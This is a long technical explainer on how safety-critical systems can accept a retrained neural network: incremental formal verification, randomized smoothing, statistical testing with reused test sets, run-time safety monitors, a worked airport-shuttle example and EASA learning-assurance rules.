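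On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on the image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. Most of the saving came from hard problems. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, because pruning shrank the tree from 345 nodes to 28, only 14 of them leaves. IVAN gained little on 83 easier problems, but those took only 16 seconds in total.

The saving depends on how far the weights move. These are the results for the five image classifiers, where a figure below 1 means that IVAN was slower than starting from scratch:

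| Change to the weights | Speed-up, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Quantization to 16 bits | 1.87 to 4.43 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 1.25 to 2.02 |
| Random change of 2 per cent to each weight | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| Random change of 5 per cent | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| Random change of 10 per cent | 0.57 to 1.05 |

When the weights were changed by 10 per cent, IVAN was slower on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues argue that even a 2 per cent change to every weight disturbs a network more than quantization or fine-tuning usually does. That is plausible for light fine-tuning, but they didn't test a retrained network, so their results don't show how IVAN would perform on the runway estimator after training on snow.

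If only the last layer changes, they also prove a limit on the size of the change within which the old tree still proves the property. The limit is the margin in the old proof divided by the greatest Euclidean length of the vector of values that the last layer receives. (For a condition on several outputs, the formula also divides by the length of the vector of coefficients that combine them.) In the example, the pruned tree guarantees an output of at least −1 and the property requires only −1.5, so the margin is 0.5. The vector (h1, h2) has a length of at most √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, so the limit is 0.5 / 2.24, or about 0.22. The change of (0.05, −0.1) has a length of about 0.11, which is below the limit, so the property still holds and the developer doesn't have to calculate any new bounds.

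A later tool, Olive, concentrates on updates that have broken a property. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it uses the old proof to judge which pieces are most likely to contain a counterexample, and checks those first. One version always follows this order, while the other sometimes tries less likely pieces in case the old proof is misleading. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines a similar order for verification from scratch, based on how deep a piece lies in the tree and how far its bound is from proving the property.

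Olive's test covered 1,445 problems on 15 networks for digits and small photographs. The changes were quantization and pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, from 0.1 per cent in one large network to 12 per cent in a small one. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN where a counterexample existed and about as fast where the property still held. This would help a developer who is trying out several retrained versions, since most may fail and rejecting them quickly saves a lot of time.

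### Old conclusions and a changed network

IVAN reuses the way the old proof divided the problem, but not its conclusions. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conclusions, but in a setting where the network stays the same and only the question about it changes. Their method records "conflicts", combinations of on and off units that can't contain a violation. When a later question covers a smaller region of inputs, or a smaller set of forbidden outputs, every recorded conflict still holds, so the verifier can skip those combinations. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast in three applications, including the search for the largest change to an input that leaves the network's answer the same.

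The method would be unsafe after retraining. In the two-unit example, the old proof yields the conflict "h2 on", because no input that switches h2 on gives an output below −1.5. When the weight on h2 is −2.6, the counterexample is among those inputs, so a verifier that reused the conflict would skip them and certify a faulty network. The method could help when the network stays the same and its operating range narrows. It wouldn't have helped with Ariane 501, where the range grew.

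### Keeping old evidence with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does allow developers to keep old results after a change of weights, and it works on much larger networks. The system adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most frequent answer. If the network gives that answer on at least a share p of the copies, where p is above one half, then no alteration of the image smaller than

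R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. With p at 0.90 and σ at 1, R is 1.28. Estimating p reliably can take 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, keep the old estimate of p and measure only how often the two networks disagree on the noisy copies. If they disagree on at most a share ζ of the copies, the new network must give the same answer on at least p − ζ of them. With ζ at 0.01, a p of 0.90 becomes 0.89 and R falls from 1.28 to 1.23.

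This saves time because a share close to zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near a half. For the same precision, estimating a true share of 0.05 takes 41,500 samples, while estimating a share of 0.5 takes 216,900. The developer also stores the old answers and the random seeds that generated the noise, so only the new network has to run.

After quantization to 8 bits, the method certified 500 images on a 110-layer classifier of small photographs in 0.71 hours, compared with 2.91 hours when starting again, a speed-up of 4.1 times. On ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, the speed-up was only 1.2 to 1.3 times, but that still saved 13 hours in one run. With the smallest 20 per cent of ResNet-50's weights set to zero, the method gave no speed-up, and at two of three noise levels it was slower than starting again.

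Retraining could reduce R by more. If the old and new networks disagreed on 10 per cent of the noisy copies, the 0.90 would fall to 0.80 and R to 0.84. An image with an old p of 0.55 would lose its certificate, even if the new network recognised it better.

The guarantee also differs from a verifier's proof. It applies to the majority vote and not to a single run of the network, so the system has to run the network many times for each image in service. It is statistical, with 99.8 per cent confidence for each image in these experiments.

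### Bounding the difference between old and new

Differential verification bounds how far the new network's output can differ from the old one's. Bounding each network separately gives a loose estimate of this difference. In the two-unit example, the old output lies between −1 and 2, and the new one, with weights of 1.05 and −2.1, lies between −1.05 and 2.1. From these ranges alone, the two outputs might differ by as much as 3.1.

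A differential verifier tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer. Here the change affects only the last layer, so h1 and h2 are the same in both networks and the outputs differ by 0.05 × h1 − 0.1 × h2. Since h1 is at most 2 and h2 at most 1, the outputs can't differ by more than 0.1. The old output was at least −1, so the new one is at least −1.1, which still meets the required minimum of −1.5.

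If an earlier layer changes, the verifier has to track the difference through each unit. If a unit's sum is negative in both networks, both versions output zero and the difference disappears there. Otherwise some of the difference can pass through, and the verifier calculates a cautious bound on it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that, for this kind of calculation, if the final bound is below a chosen ε, so is the true difference between the networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same rule for negative sums to compare two runs of one network on different inputs.

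The technique needs the two networks to be similar. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes that it gives tighter bounds than standard verifiers when the networks have the same structure and similar weights. The paper uses it for encrypted computation, which can't easily handle units with a sharp corner. A developer therefore replaces those units with smooth approximations and then has to bound how much the answers change.

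Retraining is difficult to handle this way because developers usually want some answers to change. After training on snow, the runway estimator should give very different answers on snowy images, so a single bound on the change over all inputs would be useless. The developer would need a bound for the inputs whose answers should stay the same, such as images of dry runways, but describing all such images in a form that a verifier can use is a separate problem.

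### Proofs for a whole range of weights

A proof can also cover a range of weights from the start. The verifier replaces each weight with an interval and proves that the condition holds for all weights within those intervals. This is the neural-network counterpart of EASA's exception for parameters that vary "within a range already verified".

Suppose the two output weights may each vary by 10 per cent, so one lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the other between −2.2 and −1.8. With h2 off, the output is still at least 0. With h2 on, the worst case is x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where the output is the sum of the two weights. This sum is at least 0.9 − 2.2 = −1.3, which is above −1.5. The developer may install any pair of weights in these ranges, including 1.05 and −2.1, without another proof. If the weights may vary by 20 per cent, the output can fall to 0.8 − 2.4 = −1.6, and the proof fails.

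*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) uses such interval networks to avoid repeating verification. If the updated weights stay inside the intervals, the old result still holds. Otherwise, the verifier builds new intervals around the current weights. Wider intervals tolerate larger updates but make the bounds looser, so the developer can widen them only as long as the proof still succeeds.

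In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues search for the largest region of weights in which a measured score, such as accuracy on the old task, stays above a set level. The developer can then train on any data by any method. If the new weights fall outside the region, the method moves them to the nearest point inside it. With the 10 per cent ranges above, a retrained weight of −2.6 would go back to −2.2. This makes the update safe, but the network loses some of what it learned in retraining.

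When a developer updates a network several times, the weights have to stay inside the regions for all earlier tasks at once, so they may have less room to change with each update. The team tested the method on classifying digits and small photographs, detecting hate speech, and adapting a model to several languages. It reports that the method matched or beat the usual ways of preventing a network from forgetting old tasks.

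This guarantee is weaker than a proof about every input in a region. It limits the average error on the old task, so a network can meet it and still fail on inputs the old network handled correctly. Because the developer measures this average on a finite sample, the method adds a statistical allowance in case the sample is unrepresentative.

### Retraining that preserves the proofs

Developers can also design the training procedure to protect the old proofs. Pham and Sun attach a certificate to the network for each proved property. The certificate gives a range for every unit, chosen so that if the units in one layer stay within their ranges, those in the next layer do too, and the ranges in the last layer imply the property. Anyone can check the certificate layer by layer without repeating the whole proof.

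During retraining, the method adds a few examples from the region that each certificate covers, labelled with the old network's answers. It also penalises weights that push units out of their ranges. After each pass through the data, it checks the certificates and tries to repair any that have failed.

The repair adjusts the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Suppose a unit's value must stay between 0 and 3, and after retraining its weighted sum, without the constant, ranges from 1.5 to 4. Any constant between −1.5 and −1 brings the value back into range, and the method picks the middle, −1.25. If the sum ranged from 1 to 5, no constant would work, and the method would first try to widen the permitted range without losing the property.

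Pham and Sun compared this with ordinary retraining on the new data alone:

| Networks | Properties proved before | Still proved, ordinary retraining | Still proved, their method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (42 networks) | 42 | 37 | 42 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 25 | 0 | 25 | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Small photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
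| Income prediction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 81.9% | 82.6% |

Ordinary retraining lost every proof in the two experiments where the new data were unlike the old. In those experiments, the network learned five classes and then five different ones, a much larger change than a few images of snow. Some of the lost properties may still have been true, because the verifier was incomplete. Only one ACAS Xu network needed the repair step, and its accuracy fell from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent.

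A further experiment shows that a network can keep all its proofs and still perform badly. Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, proved its robustness around 25 images, and then taught it the other digits in four rounds, two at a time. All 25 proofs survived, but the final network recognised only 34.2 per cent of the digits and got every 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 wrong. The proofs concerned only images of 0 and 1, so they could hold however the network classified the other digits. When the developers could also use a fifth of the old training data, accuracy was 89.5 per cent and all the proofs still held.

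### Network size

Guarantees get weaker as networks grow. The largest network in IVAN's main tests had 9,508 units, and Pham and Sun's had about 4,600. Pham and Sun expect their method to scale only as far as the verifier it relies on, because most of the computation goes into the proofs rather than the extra training steps. "Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification" (2023) describes deterministic methods, which include IVAN, as unable to handle networks on the scale of ImageNet classifiers. Smoothing can handle them, but it gives only a statistical guarantee about a majority vote. For the language tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues guarantee an average score, not the answer to any particular question.

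In the worst case, each extra unit can double the number of pieces to check, so a verifier that runs four times as fast may handle only two more units in the same time. The gain is larger on typical problems, because a good heuristic avoids most of the splits.

### Properties that no one can write as a formula

A verifier needs the input region and the output condition in mathematical form. The five inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so an expert can list the ranges in which "no conflict" would be a dangerous answer. For a requirement such as "detects pedestrians", the input region would have to be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody can describe that set by inequalities on pixel values, which is largely why developers use a neural network for the task.

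Robustness and fairness avoid the difficulty because they compare the network's answers with one another. A verifier can check that two similar images get the same label without knowing which label is right. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, a proof of robustness only shows that it will also miss the pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

The same distinction applies to the helicopter weight estimator. A developer could easily write "the estimate never exceeds a stated maximum" as a formula and try to prove it again after each retraining. But no formula over the 14 readings can express "the average error is below 3 per cent", because the error depends on the true weight, which is not one of the readings.

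For a camera system, a developer can prove robustness around each of, say, 1,000 test photographs that contain pedestrians, and check by hand that the network finds the pedestrian in each. After retraining, an incremental verifier can renew these proofs with less computation than proving them from scratch. Each proof covers infinitely many images, but in IVAN's main test on digits, each pixel could change by at most 2 per cent of its full brightness range. Changes that small don't turn a standing person into a crouching one, or day into night. The proofs, like the 1,000 tests, would therefore not show whether the photographs represent what the camera will meet on the road.

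## How can a retrained network be accepted without a full proof?

Where no proof covers the whole requirement, the case for accepting a retrained network rests mainly on tests, which can support only modest claims. Developers can strengthen the case by reusing evidence that remains valid after the weights change, and by designing the system so that a bad update can do little harm.

### What a run of passes shows

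Let p be the probability that the network fails on an input drawn at random from real use. If the tests are independent, the network passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 10,000, this probability falls to 5 per cent after about 30,000 tests. So if a network passes all 30,000, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 inputs. In general, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is

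−ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The 95 per cent figure describes the method, which accepts at most one in twenty of the networks that fail too often. The method also rejects many good networks. For example, a network that fails once in 20,000 inputs, half as often as the requirement allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. To reduce the effect of bad luck, a developer can decide before testing to allow one failure in about 47,000 tests, which gives the same bound.

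The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that somebody judges every answer correctly, and that the tests are independent. A camera that films one pedestrian for 30 seconds at ten images a second produces 300 images, which are closer to one independent test than to 300. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a method for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. The method gives the most pessimistic conclusion the evidence allows.

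If a test fails and the developer corrects the fault, earlier passes lose their value. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes a regulator who counts only the failure-free running since the last correction. The paper discusses whether the corrected version should then face the same number of tests as before. One objection to keeping the same number is that the failure may have shown that the team can produce a bad version, which is a reason to require more tests the second time.

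### Using the same tests for several releases

A developer who retrains every few months would like to reuse the same 30,000 tests. Each bad version has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing, so over ten releases the risk of accepting at least one could reach 50 per cent. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the developer can allow each release 0.5 per cent. This takes −ln(0.005) × 10,000, or about 53,000 tests, which is less than twice the original number and covers all ten releases.

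The calculation assumes that the developers fixed the ten versions in advance, or at least never learned the result of one before making the next. Developers who see the results can tune the next version to them. In the extreme case they add the failed test images to the training data, and the network then passes those images without improving on any others.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many tests are needed if developers learn only whether each version passed. After ten releases there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could have led the developers to a different network. Dividing the 5 per cent by 1,024 raises the requirement to about 99,000 tests, still far fewer than ten fresh sets of 53,000. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) points out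 that this kind of analysis assumes the worst case, a developer who deliberately tries to fit the hidden tests, so an honest team may need fewer. But 99,000 tests aren't enough if the developers also learn which tests failed.

Renggli and colleagues also offer an arrangement that needs fewer tests, in which developers see the results until the first pass and then have to replace the test set. Since every result before the first pass is a failure, ten attempts can involve at most ten networks, and 53,000 tests are enough. Their system counts how often a test set has been used, raises an alarm when it is exhausted, and then releases it to the developers for use in development.

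They estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 examples in a day, at two seconds each. Independent examples of dangerous situations are harder to collect than to label. Their calculations mostly concern accuracy to within one or a few percentage points. A test with a tolerance of one point can't detect a rise in failures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because both rates are well below one percent.

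### One failure in a billion hours

Targets for the worst failures are much stricter. The European railway rules, for example, allow one failure in a billion operating hours. By the formula above, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

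Testing a camera network for 3 billion hours at ten images a second would take about 100 trillion images. Replaying them faster than real time would shorten the test, but somebody would still have to collect every image and know the right answer for it.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could extrapolate reliability from the faults they had already removed. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Extrapolation is even less reliable for retraining, since each update can break cases the network previously handled correctly.

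Tests can therefore support a claim such as 1 in 10,000 for the network itself, and other parts of the system must provide the rest of the safety.

### What the old version's record adds

The old network may have years of safe operation behind it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much of this an assessor may count towards a replacement. If the old version fails at a known rate p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the most cautious estimate of the new failure rate before any tests is

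1 − (1 − p) × c.

With p at 1 in 10,000 and c at 99 per cent, this comes to about 1 in 100, because the remaining 1 per cent of doubt could hide a version that always fails. Tests soon rule out such a version, and after 1,000 passes the same cautious reasoning gives about 1 in 9,600. That takes relatively few tests, but it depends on the 99 per cent confidence, which would be very hard to justify for a retrained network.

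Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old version's record as the starting belief about the new one, even if the new one is certainly better. Suppose the old record leaves a 90 per cent chance of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 10 per cent chance of 1 in 10, and an update improves the 1 in 10 rate to 1 in 1,000. A thousand passes would rule out a version that fails once in 10 inputs, but not one that fails once in 1,000. After those passes, an assessor who started from the old beliefs would expect 1 failure in 10,000 inputs, when the right figure is about 1.4.

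Operating experience with the old version counts for much more if the change can only remove failures. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, give the example of adding an independent safety monitor with the power to act. The new system then fails only where the old one would also have failed. Retraining does not guarantee this. Under a weaker assumption of improvement, they found that a longer clean record for the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. A very long record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, and an assessor may have little reason to think the new one matches it.

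### Evidence that survives retraining

Developers can keep evidence that doesn't depend on the values of the weights. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) helps to identify this evidence by describing five components that determine a network's output if training and use are both deterministic, including the training code, the starting weights, the code that runs the trained network and the input. A developer can compare each component before and after retraining. EASA separates data management, the learning process, the implementation of the trained model and the verification of the installed model, so a developer can review the evidence stage by stage.

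| Evidence from the old version | The developer can keep it if | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of the old training images | The images, labels, labelling rules and operating conditions are the same | Check the new images, and make sure that none is also in the test set |
| Qualification of tools | The versions, settings and use are the same | Record the comparison |
| Reviews of the code that runs the network | The code and the network's structure are the same | Check that the installed network reproduces the trained one |
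| Worst-case running time | The structure, number format, compiler and processor are the same, and the time doesn't depend on the weights | Measure the time again as a check |
| Tests of surrounding software | They used fixed inputs in place of the network, and the interface is the same | Repeat the tests that ran with the old network |
| Tests of the network's answers | Never as proof of the new version | Repeat them, and use the old answers for comparison |

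Running time is often the easiest property to preserve after retraining. ACETONE, a tool that generates C code for neural networks in aircraft, produces programs with predictable timing. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends the tool to multi-core processors by calculating a schedule for the parts of the computation. If retraining changes the weights but not the network's structure, the schedule should stay the same.

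The running time can still vary with the weights, because some processors take longer to multiply numbers extremely close to zero and some libraries skip zeros. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports that floating-point arithmetic makes timing analysis inaccurate because it is hard to predict. In the paper's case study of a small racing car, the designers therefore couldn't guarantee the 100-millisecond deadline.

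Developers also have to compare the trained network with the installed one after every retraining. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) notes that training hardware has much higher mathematical performance than the computer on an aircraft. Rounding the weights to fit the smaller computer may harm the new version even if it didn't harm the old one.

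All of this requires frozen weights, because a network that keeps adjusting its weights in service has no fixed version to which the evidence could apply. Dmitriev and colleagues limit their certification proposal to networks that don't learn during operation.

### Designs that contain a change

Consider a driverless shuttle that carries passengers around an airport at 20 km/h. A neural network detects obstacles in camera images, tracking software combines the detections from successive images, and a controller applies the brakes.

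As with conventional software, the network can run in its own partition behind a fixed interface that limits what it may send, for instance to ten reports a second with distances between 0 and 60 metres. The tracking software rejects anything else. But retraining can change the meaning of reports that stay within these limits. If the tracker ignores obstacles with a confidence score below 0.6, and retraining lowers some pedestrians' scores to 0.5, the tracker will drop them.

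A conventional fallback is a simpler program, without machine learning, that takes over when something looks wrong. It could bring the shuttle to a gentle stop, for example. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes one version, the simplex architecture, in which a decision block detects an error and switches from the neural controller to one with higher assurance but lower performance.

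A run-time monitor usually triggers the switch. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists safety kernel, safety bag and emergency layer among the other names for such a monitor. The shuttle's monitor uses a laser scanner instead of the camera. At 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second), with half a second to react and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 9 metres to stop, so the monitor brakes for any object at least 40 centimetres high within that distance. The distance and height limits have their own requirement, tests and approval, and none of them depends on the network's weights.

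Other monitors depend on the weights or the training data. The white paper describes one that records which internal units are active during training and raises an alarm if an unfamiliar pattern appears in service. Retraining changes the patterns, so the developer has to record them again. Another measures how far the data in operation have moved from the training data. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a monitor that learns to predict the risk in the network's output. If such a monitor learned from the old network's mistakes, it may miss those of the new network.

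### What a monitor misses

The laser monitor can't stop the shuttle for a person lying on the road, because they are below its 40-centimetre height limit. Lowering the limit would make the shuttle brake for kerbs and puddles. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor so strict that every input triggers a warning, which makes the system safe but impairs its performance. The paper adds that many machine learning tasks have only examples and no written safety specification, so the monitor has to estimate whether an input is safe.

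*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) measures the safety that a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the loss of availability. All three can change when the network changes.

Multiplying the failure rates of the network and its monitor works only if the monitor's rate comes from misses like those of the current network. In that case, if the network misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and the monitor fails to act on 1 miss in 100, the shuttle would hit 1 obstacle in a million. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator where a neural network drove a car and a conventional laser monitor could trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through the same 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed each drive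 with the monitor switched on, so that both runs led to the same imminent crash.

The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Normal traffic: share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Normal traffic: crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
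| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles: share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove more safely alone, but in dense traffic the complete car crashed 18 per cent more often. The network had learned to handle many of the situations that the monitor was good at, and more of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 per cent. In dense traffic, the monitor also raised false alarms twice as often with the fifth version as with the first.

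Terrosi and colleagues present these figures to show that the effect can happen, not to estimate how common it is. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real product, and the experiment followed a single training run. They designed the replays so that the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, although hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. They conclude that the network and monitor must be reassessed together after every change to the network. The developer can reuse the results of the monitor's own bench tests, but has to measure again the share of dangerous situations that it resolves.

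### Trial operation, staged release and rollback

A retrained network can run in real vehicles before it controls anything. The old network still controls the brakes, while the new one receives the same images and only records its reports. Engineers then compare the two sets of reports and, to find newly broken cases, label only the images on which the versions disagree. Any error the versions share was already in the old one.

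The comparison does not reveal obstacles that both networks miss, unless another sensor or a person notices them. It also does not show how the vehicle would behave under the new network. If the new network would have braked earlier, the shuttle would have been somewhere else a second later, so the recorded images no longer show what the camera would have seen. The computer also needs enough spare capacity to run both networks without delaying the one in control.

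In a staged release, the developer gives the new version control of a few vehicles and adds more once that version meets set conditions. The early stages limit how many people a bad version can endanger, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. If ten vehicles each run for 100 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1 per 330 hours.

A developer can roll back to the previous version only if they have kept it along with everything that matches it. If the tracker has new settings for the new network, both have to be reverted together. The developer should also decide in advance which events trigger a rollback, because a team that has just spent months on an update has reasons to explain away a bad sign.

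### A retrained obstacle detector, from change record to decision

The airport's 20 shuttles each run ten hours a day and meet about five obstacles an hour. The figures in this example are invented.

In heavy rain, version 7 of the detector sometimes fails to detect people with umbrellas. The laser monitor has stopped shuttles for three such people in one month. The company opens a change record and limits shuttles to 12 km/h in heavy rain, which cuts the stopping distance from 9 metres to about 4. According to the record, the developers will produce version 8 by adding 6,000 images of rain and continuing training from version 7's weights. The network's structure, the code, the compiler, the interface and the operating area stay the same.

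The impact analysis lists the weights as modified, and the tracker and monitor as affected but unmodified. The company keeps the code reviews, tool qualification and timing analysis. It also keeps the brake controller's bench tests, which used fixed inputs. It plans to repeat every test of the detector's outputs and every test that ran the detector with the tracker or monitor.

Before the developers see any results, the safety team sets limits on newly broken cases. It uses 20,000 recorded encounters, chosen to include many difficult ones, and has stored version 7's answers for them. The detector should report an obstacle by the time it is 13 metres away, which allows gentle braking.

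| Severity | Error | Limit on newly broken cases | First candidate: fixed / newly broken | Second candidate: fixed / newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | No report before 9 metres, so only the monitor can stop the shuttle in time | 0 | 14 / 2 | 13 / 0 |
| Serious | Report between 13 and 9 metres, so the shuttle brakes hard and standing passengers may fall | 5 | 41 / 6 | 38 / 4 |
| Minor | False report, so the shuttle stops needlessly | 30 | 55 / 22 | 50 / 27 |

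The safety team rejects the first candidate, although it makes 12 fewer critical errors overall and would arguably protect more people, because both critical cases it newly gets wrong involve people crouching beside luggage trolleys in dry weather, when shuttles travel at full speed. The errors it corrects happen in rain, when the temporary speed limit already reduces the danger. The developers train again with a heavier penalty for errors on cases that version 7 got right, and the second candidate meets all the limits.

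The developers have now tuned the network to these 20,000 encounters, so the zero in the table doesn't support a statistical bound. The bound comes from a separate set of 99,000 encounters, drawn at random from a full year of operation and held by a separate test team. The team tells the developers only whether a version passes, and it may use the set for up to ten versions. Version 8 is the fourth to be tested on the set, since the first candidate never reached this test. Version 8 makes no critical errors on the set, so the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it makes them in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters.

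Next the team tests the detector with the monitor in 100,000 simulated encounters that are harder than normal operation. Version 7 made 48 critical errors, and the monitor prevented 45 collisions. Version 8 makes 20, and the monitor prevents 18. The share of errors in which the monitor prevents a collision falls from 94 to 90 per cent, because the detector now finds many of the upright people that the laser also saw. Collisions fall from 3 to 2, too small a difference to show that the shuttle is safer. Both collisions under version 8 involve a person lying on the road. The company records this as a remaining hazard and starts a separate change to the monitor.

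Version 8 then runs for 30 days on all 20 shuttles without control of the brakes. In about 30,000 encounters, reviewers find no critical errors among its disagreements with version 7 or among the monitor's interventions. This would again give a bound of 1 in 10,000 if the encounters were independent, but they aren't, because the shuttles pass the same places every day. It also rains heavily on only four of the days, so the evidence for the conditions that prompted the change is about 4,000 encounters, or a bound of roughly 1 in 1,300.

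In the first stage of the release, two shuttles use version 8 for two weeks with an attendant on board. Ten shuttles then use it for a month, or 3,000 hours in total. Under version 7 the monitor intervened about 6 times in 1,000 hours, so the company would expect 18 interventions if nothing had changed. It will return to version 7 if there are more than 27, which would happen in only about 2 per cent of such months if the rate were unchanged. Any critical error also triggers a rollback. A rollback would also restore the speed limit in rain.

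The monitor intervenes 12 times, and nobody reports a critical error. Once it has any legally required approval, the company installs version 8 on all the shuttles and lifts the speed limit in rain. Version 8 becomes the baseline, and each shuttle keeps a copy of version 7 and its tracker settings. The test team can use the hidden test set for six more versions before having to collect a new one.

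## What do regulators require when a machine-learning component changes?

For aircraft, trains and cars, the requirements for a retrained network are still mostly guidance, drafts and general software rules. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, would require the developer to repeat almost all of the learning work, and the railway standard advises against machine learning in safety functions. Medical devices have a working procedure, in which American manufacturers can get a range of future retraining approved in advance. For large general-purpose models, the question is often who is responsible after a change, which the European Commission decides by the amount of computation involved.

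### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA developed learning assurance to address the gap between requirements and trained weights, and set it out in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Developers still work from requirements at the level of the aircraft system, but for the layers that training produces, they have to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to data it has never seen, and stay robust in adverse conditions such as fog.

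EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a report written with the company Daedalean, arranges the work in the shape of a W. Conventional development is usually drawn as a V, down through requirements and design and up again through testing. The W has a second dip for the learning:

1. Allocate requirements to the machine-learning component.
2. Collect and prepare the data.
3. Plan the learning process and train the model.
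4. Verify the trained model.
5. Implement it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.
6. Check the data and the learning independently.
7. Verify the component's requirements.

Much of this evidence concerns the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the component has to work. For the runway estimator, these might include the light, the weather and the slope of the runway. EASA expects developers to evaluate the trained model's performance over all pairs of these parameters. For example, six parameters with four settings each form 15 pairs with 16 combinations per pair, or 240 combinations in total, compared with 4,096 for all six parameters at once. Adding snow as a fifth kind of weather creates 20 new combinations, which need new images. Retraining also changes the weights, so the developer has to measure the original 240 again.

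EASA limits how critical the component may be. For supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, it won't at first accept components that contain Level A or Level B items. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only Level D. Designers also can't reduce the level of an item inside the component, though they sometimes can in conventional systems with independent backups. EASA intends to revisit these limits after gaining experience.

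### Changing or reusing a trained model

The configuration baseline of a trained component includes more than that of ordinary software. EASA wants developers to put the collected data, the training, validation and test sets, and the tools that transformed the data under configuration control along with the frozen model. Adding 200 images of snow to a dataset is therefore a recorded change, even before anyone retrains the model.

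Before building an already trained model into a new component, the developer must carry out an impact assessment that compares the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance with what the component needs. The assessment also covers the technical documentation, any licensing restrictions and the assurance level required. The developer uses the result to plan the rest of the learning assurance.

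Retrained models get few exemptions. EASA discusses retraining under "transfer learning", in which a developer further trains an existing model for a new or adapted task, often leaving the early layers frozen. The objectives for requirements, data, training and implementation then apply again, though the developer may be exempt from one data objective. The developer can take credit for what is already known about how to explain the original model's results, but has to add to that knowledge for the new model.

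EASA also distinguishes four kinds of change to the surroundings of a model that it or another authority has already approved, and identifies which requirements and architecture objectives apply to each.

| Change | EASA's example | Work on requirements and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Recheck the limits of the operating conditions; no new data quality requirements |
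| Application | A detector of aircraft is reused to detect drones | All of it |
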